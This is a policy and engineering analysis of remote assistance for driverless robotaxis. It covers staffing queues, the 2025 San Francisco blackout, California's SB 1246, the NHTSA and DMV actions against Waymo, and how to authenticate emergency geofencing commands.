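| Normal role of staff | Advice when the car requests it | Advice when the car or a rider requests it; staff may also change the car's path | Guidance when the car requests it; staff also monitor the fleet |
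| Direct control | None in service; a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, so far used only in training | As a last resort, from a standstill and at up to 10 mph | None |
| Location of staff | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Texas and California | Several centres in the United States |
| Staff on duty | About 70 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| How often staff help | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
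| Signal delay, one way | Typically 0.15 s from the US, 0.25 s from abroad | Not disclosed | 0.33 s at worst |

Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a field worker or a first responder. Its staff can also move the car a short distance forwards or backwards, restart its systems and change its destination. At Waymo, the US-based team that works with emergency responders also handles collisions.

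Waymo won't say how often its staff help, calling it a trade secret. This is the most important missing figure, because it determines how many staff a fleet needs. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote in November 2023, shortly after the company paused its driverless service, that its cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4% of the time. At 2%, a fleet of 3,000 cars would keep 60 employees busy at any moment, which is close to Waymo's 70. Waymo's rate is probably lower, since the company reports a large fall in requests per mile and never has every car on the road.

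### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The fullest public record is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments. The first firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. and had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic before more units could get in.

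Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, about two per car. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), wrongly count each stop as a separate car. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on, which left up to 64 cars for people to retrieve. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 and first responders two, but the city has records of responders moving at least four.

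The worst delays came in the early evening. At 5:14 p.m. an ambulance set out for a call near 7th and Natoma Streets, and a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. Meanwhile, another Waymo on Grant Avenue was blocking a fire crew's way to a burning building. A dispatcher called about it at 5:43 and was still on hold at 5:53.

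Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., because suspending rides doesn't free cars that are already stuck. Stalled Waymos blocked public transit in at least seven places and held up one vehicle for 41 minutes.

Dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. They spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. The calls took dispatchers' time when about 40% more people than usual were calling 911. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo himself. He had also had to do this on 8 June 2025, after dispatchers had spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting effective help.

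SFMTA acknowledges that it can't use its records to fully separate the harm caused by the cars from the harm caused by the outage. The city identified 42 reported incidents with self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and it believes staff were too busy to record many others.

### What Waymo changed

The exception for dark traffic lights mostly worked. Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation first, and with so many signals out, the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet. The software can resolve most requests by itself, but this probably helped little here, because a dark traffic light does not come back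 on while a car waits.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem during the blackout appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. The evidence at least partly supports him, because Waymo had written a sensible exception but required human approval to use it, and had too few people to give that approval. However, the cars requested approval because of a software rule, and engineers could have predicted its effect in a large blackout.

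Waymo's main remedy is to send its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company said it had also revised its response to outages and improved its staffing for major incidents, but it could not say how many people it had added. Chinmay Jain, one of its directors, said Waymo forecasts demand for remote assistance in detail and can increase the supply. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, said afterwards that the company's support was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster.

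### How the queue grows

If N cars stop at once, each needs s minutes of an employee's time, and c employees are free, the last car gets its answer after

T = N × s / c

If 1,000 cars request help at once and each takes an employee one minute, 10 employees need 100 minutes to clear them all and 50 employees need 20. The longest wait falls by 80%, but the number of cars standing for two minutes or more falls by only 4%, from 990 to 950, because the larger team still answers only 50 cars in the first minute. It is therefore hard to tell from the figure of 1,593 stops how long the streets were blocked, and Waymo has kept the length of each stop confidential.

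A real blackout is worse than a single wave of requests, because cars that have been helped soon reach another dark signal. Suppose each of 800 cars reaches a dark signal every 3 minutes and requests help at half of these signals, and each request takes a minute to answer. Each car then drives for 6 minutes between requests. If 70 employees do nothing else, they answer 70 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer every 800/70 = 11.4 minutes. It spends 6 of those minutes driving and one being helped, so it waits for the other 4.4. At any moment, about 310 cars are stopped in the queue.

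Companies can run with few staff on normal days because the cars' problems are mostly unrelated. If an average of 50 requests need attention at any moment, and the requests are independent, chance variation will push the number above 70 less than 1% of the time, so a team of 70 is almost always enough. But a blackout gives every car in the area the same problem, and a storm does much the same with flooded streets and fallen branches, so demand can double within minutes. The company would not learn of this risk from years of ordinary data, since its staff would have coped on almost every day.

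An emergency can also slow down the remote staff, because a flooded street takes longer to assess than a set of traffic cones and the mobile network may be congested.

### More staff, fewer requests or a default action

In the example with 800 cars, about 115 employees would almost eliminate the wait. The extra 45 would have little to do on most days, and a company cannot train them after the lights go out. It could train other office staff in advance to answer simple questions, but they would also need access to a working computer and network.

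Reducing the number of requests is cheaper than adding employees. The queue also nearly disappears with the original 70 employees if only 28% of the dark signals produce a request instead of half. One employee could confirm that a whole district has lost power, and the company could send that answer to every car there. This would replace hundreds of requests with one, although a wrong answer would reach every car. Waymo's outage updates seem to use the same idea.

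The company can also give the car a default action to take if no employee answers in time. For example, after 20 seconds at a dark junction, the car could treat it as a four-way stop and cross if its sensors detect a clear path. This limits the wait however long the queue is, but the car sometimes acts without an employee's check. If the software alone would make a dangerous choice at one dark signal in 1,000, a day with 7,000 crossings could include seven such choices.

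Each type of request to a remote employee needs its own default for what the car does until it gets an answer. If the traffic lights at a junction are out, the car can proceed carefully, because human drivers expect vehicles to take turns there. A car that is unsure whether it is looking at a school bus should stay where it is, even if this blocks the lane.

Zoox says in its letter that it also monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more people or transfer requests to another centre. Reducing the number of cars on the road helps if the company does it before the emergency, as with a fleet pause before a storm, but it would not have freed the cars already stopped at San Francisco's junctions.

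### How many cars one person can supervise

The best-known recent experiment is Bogg and Birrell's *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025). Earlier estimates of how many automated vehicles or robots one person could supervise ranged from 2 to 12, partly because most studies mixed watching the vehicles with intervening. Bogg and Birrell separated the two tasks. They had 24 people watch three to nine simulated cars in a suburb modelled on Coventry, England. The participants only had to spot cars that might need help and pass them to a separate remote operator.

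Participants were most aware of what was happening when they watched five cars, and monitoring worked best with five to seven. They could watch nine for a while without doing much worse. With only three, they tended to micromanage, mistaking ordinary situations for problems and handing over control needlessly. More staff per car is therefore not always safer, at least when their job is to monitor.

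Screen design matters too. A follow-up study, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), found that a visual alert based on the probability that a car would need help reduced unnecessary interventions. But participants in the original research told Coventry University that too many messages became distracting.

The review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* notes commercial proposals for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles, and warns that remote operation differs fundamentally from driving inside a vehicle. A company cannot assume that a good in-car safety driver will be an equally good remote operator.

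None of these figures applies directly to Waymo, whose staff answer occasional requests for help rather than watching cars. The number of cars each employee can serve therefore depends on how often the cars need help and for how long. If each car needed one minute of help every 100 minutes, one employee could serve about 50 cars and be busy half the time. The experiment is more relevant to Zoox, whose staff monitor the fleet.

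### The dispute over staffing ratios

After the blackout, Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that regulators need to control how companies use remote staff, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). A California bill, SB 1246, proposed requiring at least one remote employee for every five robotaxis at all times. With 3,000 cars in service, Waymo would need 600 people on duty instead of about 70 (one for every 43 cars).

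The service workers' union SEIU, which sponsored the bill, cited the blackout and the 53-minute call. The industry's trade association replied that lawmakers should first see how well the state's new 30-second limit for answering emergency officials works. In June 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended removing the ratio. Its staff argued that the technology will keep improving and that research supports ratios higher than one to five.

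That analysis relied on Bogg and Birrell's experiment, which is a poor basis for either side, because it measured how many cars people can watch and not how many requests they can answer. The queue formula gives the union a better argument. If a whole fleet stops at once and each car needs one minute, the last car waits as many minutes as there are cars per employee. At one to five, it waits 5 minutes whatever the size of the fleet, and at one to 43 it waits 43 minutes. (An emergency in one city is less severe, since staff from elsewhere can help. Seventy free employees would clear 829 cars in about 12 minutes.)

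But a fixed ratio does not account for how often the cars need help. A company that halved its cars' requests would still have to employ the same number of people, and a company with poor software could meet the ratio and still leave its cars stranded. A maximum waiting time for the cars' requests would be a better rule, because a company could meet it with more staff, better software or safe defaults. The regulator would have to test compliance in a simulated blackout, since almost any company could meet the limit when few cars need help. The existing 30-second limit covers calls from emergency officials, not requests from cars.

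### Wrong answers from staff

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, the car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, injuring no one.

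The car had been the first vehicle to stop, and without the employee's answer it would probably have correctly stayed stopped for longer. This incident led Markey's office to doubt that the software would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified for this kind of question, because no obstacle blocked the car's path and the software had no other reason to wait once the employee had ruled out a school bus.

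Markey's office also asked whether the employee held an American driving licence and whether network delay played a part. The investigators have not yet determined the cause. But the employee answered from Michigan, so this case is not evidence against Waymo's staff in the Philippines. Five human drivers passed the bus in all, and some were passing it at the time, which may have misled the employee.

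A company could require a second employee to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each person were wrong once in 1,000 answers and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in a million. The real improvement would be smaller, because both would be looking at the same video. A second check would double the work for these requests, but they are rare enough that this should hardly affect the queue. The software could also reject any "No" answer if it detects flashing red lights in the car's camera images.

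The NTSB reports that after a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a remote employee in Novi called 911 and later instructed the car to move to the kerb.

### Network delay and lost signals

Remote driving depends on a fast connection. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make it dangerous. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4.2 m in that time, so the employee would see it about one car length behind its actual position. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car travels 1.3 m, which is a good reason for the limit.

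Signal delay matters much less when remote employees only give advice. Waymo's staff in the Philippines have an extra delay of about 100 milliseconds each way, but a person needs several seconds to look and answer, and the street can change far more in that time. The check before the car acts has to account for both the signal delay and the response time. No study has yet shown what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The companies' figures vary widely. May Mobility's signal usually takes 100 to 140 milliseconds but can take 500, while Motional's takes 300 milliseconds from the car to the employee and 80 on the way back.

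A lost signal is more serious, especially because it can affect many cars in one area. In August 2023, about ten Cruise robotaxis blocked streets in San Francisco's North Beach. Cruise blamed poor connections caused by the crowds at a music festival on the other side of the city. A Waymo spokesperson quoted by LightSource attributed some of the delayed confirmations during the 2025 blackout to the outage's "impact on local connectivity". Waymo has not published how many were delayed for this reason, so it is unclear how much of the backlog more staff could have prevented.

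Waymo, Zoox and Nuro all design their cars to stop safely by themselves if they lose contact with remote employees. This works for one car on a street with room at the kerb. In a blackout, traffic may already fill the street, and LightSource notes that many Waymos stopped in the middle of traffic instead of pulling over. A company could reduce the risk by connecting each car to two mobile networks and having it leave the junction before stopping to wait for an answer. If a car is already blocking the street and has no signal, remote employees can't help, and somebody at the scene has to move it.

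## Commands from police, firefighters and regulators

Firefighters blocked by a stalled robotaxi are usually closer to it than anyone from the company. Since 1 July 2026, California law has let them reach a remote employee quickly, use the car's override system if it has one, and order the company to keep its cars out of an area. Regulators can change where a whole fleet may drive, but they do not deal with individual cars on individual streets.

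### Calling the company or moving the car

Section 38751 of the California Vehicle Code requires a self-driving car company to give dispatchers a dedicated phone line, staffed whenever one of its cars is on a public road. Each car must also have a two-way voice device that an officer standing beside it can use. A remote employee must answer either one within 30 seconds, and must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or have it move as the official directs.

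Under this rule, a 53-minute hold like the one during San Francisco's blackout would be illegal. But the 30-second limit applies only to answering the call, and the law sets no limit on how long it takes to move the car after that. If a firefighter waits 30 seconds for an answer, spends 20 explaining where the car should go, waits 15 while the employee checks the cameras, and waits another 25 while the car backs out of the way, the fire engine gets through after 90 seconds.

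An override system inside the car can be faster, because a trained firefighter can use it without speaking to anyone. The law does not require every car to have one, but if a car does, the company must give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation noted that Waymo's cars already have one. To move a Zoox, which has no steering wheel, firefighters need a remote employee and a working network.

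Freight trucks of 10,001 pounds or more are exempt from the rules on voice devices and override access, but their operators must still answer the phone line and respond to geofencing messages. This leaves responders with the fewest options for the vehicles that are hardest to push aside, although the California DMV may write separate rules for these trucks.

Conklin (2026) points out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that the current law also does not require the company to send anyone to the scene. If a car has lost power and nobody can move it remotely, the local fire or police department may have to deal with it alone.

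### One geofencing message, from sender to car

An emergency geofencing message applies to many cars at once. For example, if a gas main breaks at a city intersection, the fire department could send one to get every robotaxi out of the surrounding streets.

An agency first notifies the company that it wants to send such messages, and the company then has 30 business days, or about six weeks, to supply the necessary information. A fire department that gives notice only on the day of a fire may therefore be unable to send messages during it.

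At 5 p.m. a dispatcher sends the location and an initial duration, say two hours. Under the law, the location can be a street address, an intersection, coordinates or any other customary description. But an address or intersection is a point, and the company's software needs an area. If the dispatcher means a circle with a 300 m radius and the company draws one with a 100 m radius, robotaxis can keep driving in eight-ninths of the danger zone. An outline drawn on a shared map would avoid this mismatch.

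By 5:02 p.m. the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. For cars outside the area, this works like a hard ban in the route planner. Cars already inside need the area's roads to get out, so the planner should let them drive to the boundary, preferably by a street that the fire engines are not using to come in.

The cars then need time to drive out. A car 400 m inside the zone that averages 20 km/h takes another 72 seconds, so it leaves more than three minutes after the dispatcher sent the message. More cars may also arrive before the company acts. At 40 km/h, a car about 1.3 km away can reach the zone in two minutes, and if 60 robotaxis an hour normally pass through these streets, two more will enter on average before the direction goes out.

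California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies must direct their fleets "to leave the identified areas within two minutes". A reader could take this to mean that the cars will be gone by then. The regulation's two-minute limit applies only to issuing the direction, which is understandable because a company controls its own messages but not the traffic. Even so, the dispatcher needs to know how many cars are still in the area and where they are, and a company could easily report this.

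Some cars cannot leave because a fire engine or hose is blocking the only exit, and driving over a hose can cut off the water. In *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Advances*, Senator Dave Cortese's office describes a driverless car stranded near a grass fire by Redwood City in August 2025 that could not be redirected. A trapped car should pull aside, stop and contact a remote employee, who can ask the crew where they want it. The company needs to program this response in advance, because an instruction to leave is dangerous when the only way out runs through the emergency.

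The ban ends after two hours unless an official extends it. A crew still fighting a fire may forget to extend it, and robotaxis would then start coming back. Reminding the dispatcher ten minutes before the ban expires could prevent this and would take almost no effort.

The power also does not cover planned events, because the law defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists disruption around San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks among Waymo's troubles, but such shows are planned, so a city has to manage them with ordinary road closures and the company's cooperation. Another gap is that a geofencing message can only keep cars away. During an evacuation, officials might want to exclude ordinary trips but admit empty cars collecting residents, and the law does not provide for a message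 that does both.

### What SB 1246 changes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. The table compares the version the Assembly's transportation committee considered on 22 June with the final text.

| Subject | June version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staffing | At least one remote employee for every five robotaxis | Enough staff to respond immediately to every request for help |
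| Location and licence | All remote staff and on-site technicians must be in the United States and hold a California licence | Only remote drivers must be in the United States, with a licence valid in California |
| Clearing a blocked road | Within 5 minutes if the car can drive, or 30 if it needs a technician or a tow | The company must send a technician immediately; the DMV writes guidelines on arrival times |
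| Moving a car by hand | An override system in every commercial driverless vehicle | If a car lacks manual controls, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, move it or switch it off |
| Fines | $1,000 to $10,000 for obstructing vehicles | Up to $5,000 for failing to send a technician or notify a city; up to $10,000 per car that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes |
| Reports to the state | Monthly | Quarterly |

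Taken literally, the new staffing rule is stricter than a ratio, because it would require as many employees as cars if a whole fleet stopped at once. But the law lets each company use its own planning to work out the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions its network must handle. A company that does not plan for a citywide blackout will arrive at a low number. The duty to respond immediately also lapses if a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the car, which is quite likely during a blackout. A better rule would specify the emergency that a company has to plan for, such as half its cars in a city requesting help within ten minutes.

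Limiting the location rule to remote drivers lets Waymo keep its advisers in the Philippines. According to the law's introductory findings, anyone "providing remote input" must be in the United States to keep signal delays short, but the binding section does not require this of advisers. The binding section is better because signal delay has little effect on advice. The transportation committee had also warned that people need to live in California to get a California licence, and that the US Supreme Court has generally been sceptical of residency requirements for jobs.

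The committee called fixed arrival times unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable. It cited an estimate that drivers in Los Angeles lose an average of 87 hours a year to congestion. The final law leaves the times to the DMV, which must consider whether the incident is on a freeway or an evacuation route and how many of the company's cars are nearby. Leaving the times to the DMV is sensible, but the final law calls for guidelines, which are weaker than the regulations that the June version called for.

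The largest fine still depends on a 30-minute limit, and the clock starts only when an official requests a technician. A car could block an ambulance for 29 minutes after the request without the company risking the $10,000 fine. *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), confirms that the maximum is $10,000 per vehicle. The fines are also small for a large operator. Waymo told CBS News that it serves over half a million trips a week, so one $10,000 fine every week would cost it about two cents a trip. Companies will probably be influenced more by the DMV's power to restrict permits and by the required quarterly publication of each company's response figures.

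SB 1246 also requires companies to notify a city when a shared fault affects many of their cars. In July the Assembly's Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned that dispatchers could receive a stream of notices about minor faults, because the draft covered any event that might affect "multiple" vehicles. The final law applies when a "substantial number" of a company's cars in one jurisdiction stop working or are likely to. It doesn't define "substantial", although 20 stalled cars would overwhelm a small town but not San Francisco.

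From July 2028, companies will have to acknowledge each geofencing message within two minutes, which will confirm that they received it but not that their cars have left the area. Until then, a dispatcher who gets no reply can't tell whether the company received the message.

The state commission that sets police training standards will write uniform guidelines for training responders to use overrides, and will certify each company's training materials. Otherwise, a firefighter might have to remember a different procedure for each company's cars.

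### The federal letter

A week after California's rules took effect, the federal regulator, NHTSA, addressed the same problem nationally. Its letter of 8 July to driverless car developers described "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders" (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had documented cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) identified Waymo as the target.

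The letter calls these failures a "functional insufficiency". Engineers use the term when a system's design or performance is inadequate for a situation it will encounter, even though nothing has broken. The letter also rejects the possible defence that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". Both points make it harder for a company to treat each incident as bad luck, and could support a later recall.

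The letter asks developers to focus on the problem and promises meetings by the end of July, but it gives no figures and sets no standard that a car must meet. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* mentions national performance standards and new safety guidance, the first major update since 2017, but both were still at an early stage.

The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Kevin Mullin that would require a hotline staffed around the clock and a federal rule on emergency response within two years. According to the article, the bill is not expected to advance in this Congress. Waymo had driverless operations in 11 cities by July, and California's 30-second and two-minute limits do not apply in most of them because they are outside the state.

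Federal law also restricts what California can require, because states generally may not impose vehicle safety standards that conflict with federal ones. The transportation committee warned that a state-designed override system might be invalid for this reason. The final version of SB 1246 reduces that risk by specifying what remote staff must be able to do and letting the company choose the equipment.

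### Police instructions in Germany

In Germany, section 36 of the Road Traffic Regulations requires road users to follow police officers' signals and instructions, which take priority over traffic lights, signs and other rules. Road users must still take care, so a driver waved on by an officer is still responsible for avoiding pedestrians.

A driverless vehicle's duty to obey traffic law should therefore include obeying an officer's hand signals. If the software cannot interpret a signal, the vehicle must stop safely and contact its technical supervisor, who could speak to the officer and tell the vehicle how to proceed.

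California's 30-second limit is more precise and easier to test than the rule in Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving, which requires the supervisor to contact the passengers "without delay" after a safe stop. The German law is clearer about conflicting commands, because it requires the vehicle to refuse any manoeuvre that would put people at risk. California's section 38751 requires the remote employee to be able to move the car as an official directs, but does not say what should happen if the car's sensors detect a person in the way. A company would be wise to follow the German rule on conflicting commands, because a firefighter in front of the car may not see a colleague kneeling behind it.

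Both approaches depend on the car recognising that an official is giving it an order, which Waymo's cars failed to do on a California freeway in November 2026.

### How California took Waymo off the freeways

In April and May 2026, about six months after freeway rides began, Waymo's software failed several times to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the cars, told CBS News that it drove through a construction zone with police in the distance "and it sped up". The police chased the car, which eventually left the highway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

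In May, Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. The construction-zone recall followed in June and covered nearly 3,900 cars. Waymo resumed freeway rides in July and extended them to Austin in September.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from running driverless cars on any California freeway, even for testing. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the department also cited similar incidents on 18 May. According to CBS News, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective measures.

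The California DMV normally has to give a company 30 days' written notice before restricting its permit, which would have kept the cars on the freeways until at least 11 December. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which it defines as a substantial likelihood that a severe injury may occur before an investigation can be completed. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, but this is a weak answer because the test is about the risk of future injury. The finding seems reasonable, since construction workers on a closed freeway have little protection from a car travelling at speed.

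When a regulator narrows a system's operating limits, the new limit should depend on something the system can reliably detect. A ban on construction zones alone would have relied on the software to recognise them, which it had failed to do. A ban on all freeways is broader, but any car can use its map to identify a freeway.

The department could have tried a smaller restriction, such as banning freeway driving only at night, when road agencies schedule much of their work. This would have preserved daytime trips, but emergency repairs and traffic breaks can happen at any hour. The full ban also has a safety drawback, because it moves trips to city streets, where there are more pedestrians and junctions. Human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on other roads, and the same may be true of robotaxis.

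California DMV may immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their automated driving system. The recall over flooded roads apparently still lacked a final remedy in November, so on a plain reading of the rules, the department could have taken Waymo's whole driverless fleet off the road. Instead, it still allowed the company to operate on surface streets. Under the rules before April 2026, the department would have had to choose between a fleet-wide shutdown and doing nothing.

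The freeway restriction has no end date. Waymo must submit data showing how it has corrected the problem, and the DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. A company can also request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

The regulations do not specify how much evidence is enough. By the statistical rule used for false alarms at red lights, Waymo would need to pass about 3,000 construction zones without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that it fails at fewer than one in 1,000. If 50 test cars each met two zones a night, that would take 30 nights. Waymo can collect the data with people behind the wheel, which the ban still permits. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that the department also expects the cars to handle emergency vehicles. Traffic breaks are much less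 common than roadworks, so Waymo will probably have to stage them on a test track.

California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo suspended freeway rides elsewhere too. This made sense because its cars run the same software in Phoenix as in San Francisco. The recall over closed freeway lanes followed the same month.

A geofencing message would not have prevented either November incident. Roadworks are usually planned, so they do not count as an emergency under the law. A traffic break is often sudden, but the company has two minutes to act, and a car at 100 km/h travels 3.3 km in that time. On a freeway, the car itself has to recognise cones, flashing lights and a patrol car weaving across the lanes.

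### Protecting the channel from false commands

Anyone who wants to cause disruption could target the channel that dispatchers use to clear self-driving cars from a neighbourhood. The DMV requires companies to certify that their cars meet current industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". But section 38751 does not specify how a company should check who sent a geofencing message, and it allows "commonly available communication methods". Agencies and companies therefore need to agree on how to verify the sender when they set up the channel.

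**Sender authentication** confirms that a message comes from an authorised official. A digital signature does this well because only the agency's system can produce it, and the company's computer can verify it in a fraction of a second. If something goes wrong, such as an expired dispatcher login or a network outage, the company has to call the dispatch centre back on a number it already holds, which could easily take a minute.

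In a large wildfire, many of the firefighters come from other counties and may have no account with the company. They could ask the local dispatch centre to send the message for them, which would take perhaps 30 seconds on the radio. Giving every fire crew in the state its own login would be faster, but somebody could lose or misuse any of those logins.

When an automatic check fails, the company has to decide whether to obey first and call back later. Let q be the share of such messages that are genuine, D the harm from delaying a genuine message, and F the harm from obeying a false one until somebody discovers it. Obeying first is better when

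q × D > (1 − q) × F

If 99% of the messages are genuine, obeying before verifying does less harm on average unless a false message does more than 99 times as much harm as a delay. Closing two streets for five minutes does little harm, but a minute's delay in closing them could send another car towards a gas leak. Stopping every robotaxi in a city could block ambulances everywhere, so a company should verify that command first. The share of genuine messages also depends on the policy, because loose checks would attract more false ones.

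**Limited powers** reduce the harm that a false command can do. The check can then vary with the command, as in this illustrative scheme:

| Command | Likely harm if false | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a few streets for up to an hour | Detours | Obey at once, then call back |
| Leave a whole district | Congestion, and passengers dropped in the wrong place | Valid signature, or a call-back first |
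| Stop every car in a city | Blocked streets and delayed ambulances | Approval from two officials and a company manager |
| Move one car a few metres | A collision at low speed | A remote employee views the scene; the software still brakes for obstacles |

No geofencing message should be able to switch off a car's collision avoidance or set its speed, and an agency should be able to close roads only in its own jurisdiction. The jurisdiction limit delays closures when a disaster crosses a county line, because a second agency has to approve them. Neighbouring counties could avoid most of this delay by agreeing on joint zones before the fire season.

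The override system inside a car needs limits too, because a thief or an attacker might use it. A company could restrict manual driving to walking pace and alert its staff whenever somebody activates the system. Walking pace is fast enough to clear the way for a fire engine, but driving the car 400 m away from a fire would take a firefighter almost five minutes. If the network is working, a remote employee could lift the limit after speaking to the firefighter.

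**Expiry times** make sure a false or forgotten command eventually ends. California's law requires an initial duration but sets no maximum. With a 30-minute limit, a crew at a six-hour fire would have to renew the closure 11 times, and one missed renewal could let cars back in. With a two-hour limit, the crew would renew it only twice, but a false closure could last four times as long. The company could use the shorter limit for unverified messages and the longer one for signed messages.

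**Logs** take almost no time to keep if the system writes them automatically. Each entry should record the sender, the area, the duration, when the company gave its direction and when the last car left. The company and the agency should each keep a copy, so that neither can alter the record without the other noticing. Comparing the copies regularly would reveal false messages and show how long genuine ones take to clear the streets. However, logs can't stop a false command in progress, and they may reveal where passengers were travelling, so access to them should be limited.

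**A safe default** determines what a car does when it loses contact with the company or the company cannot verify a command. A car that has lost contact should keep observing the closures it already has until they expire. If a new closure is unverified, the company can route cars outside the area around it while an employee calls back to check. Cars already inside can keep driving carefully and stop for any emergency scene they detect. A false message would therefore send a few passengers on a detour. If the message is genuine, the cars inside will leave perhaps a minute late, so a crew that needs the street clear at once should still use the phone line or the override in the car.
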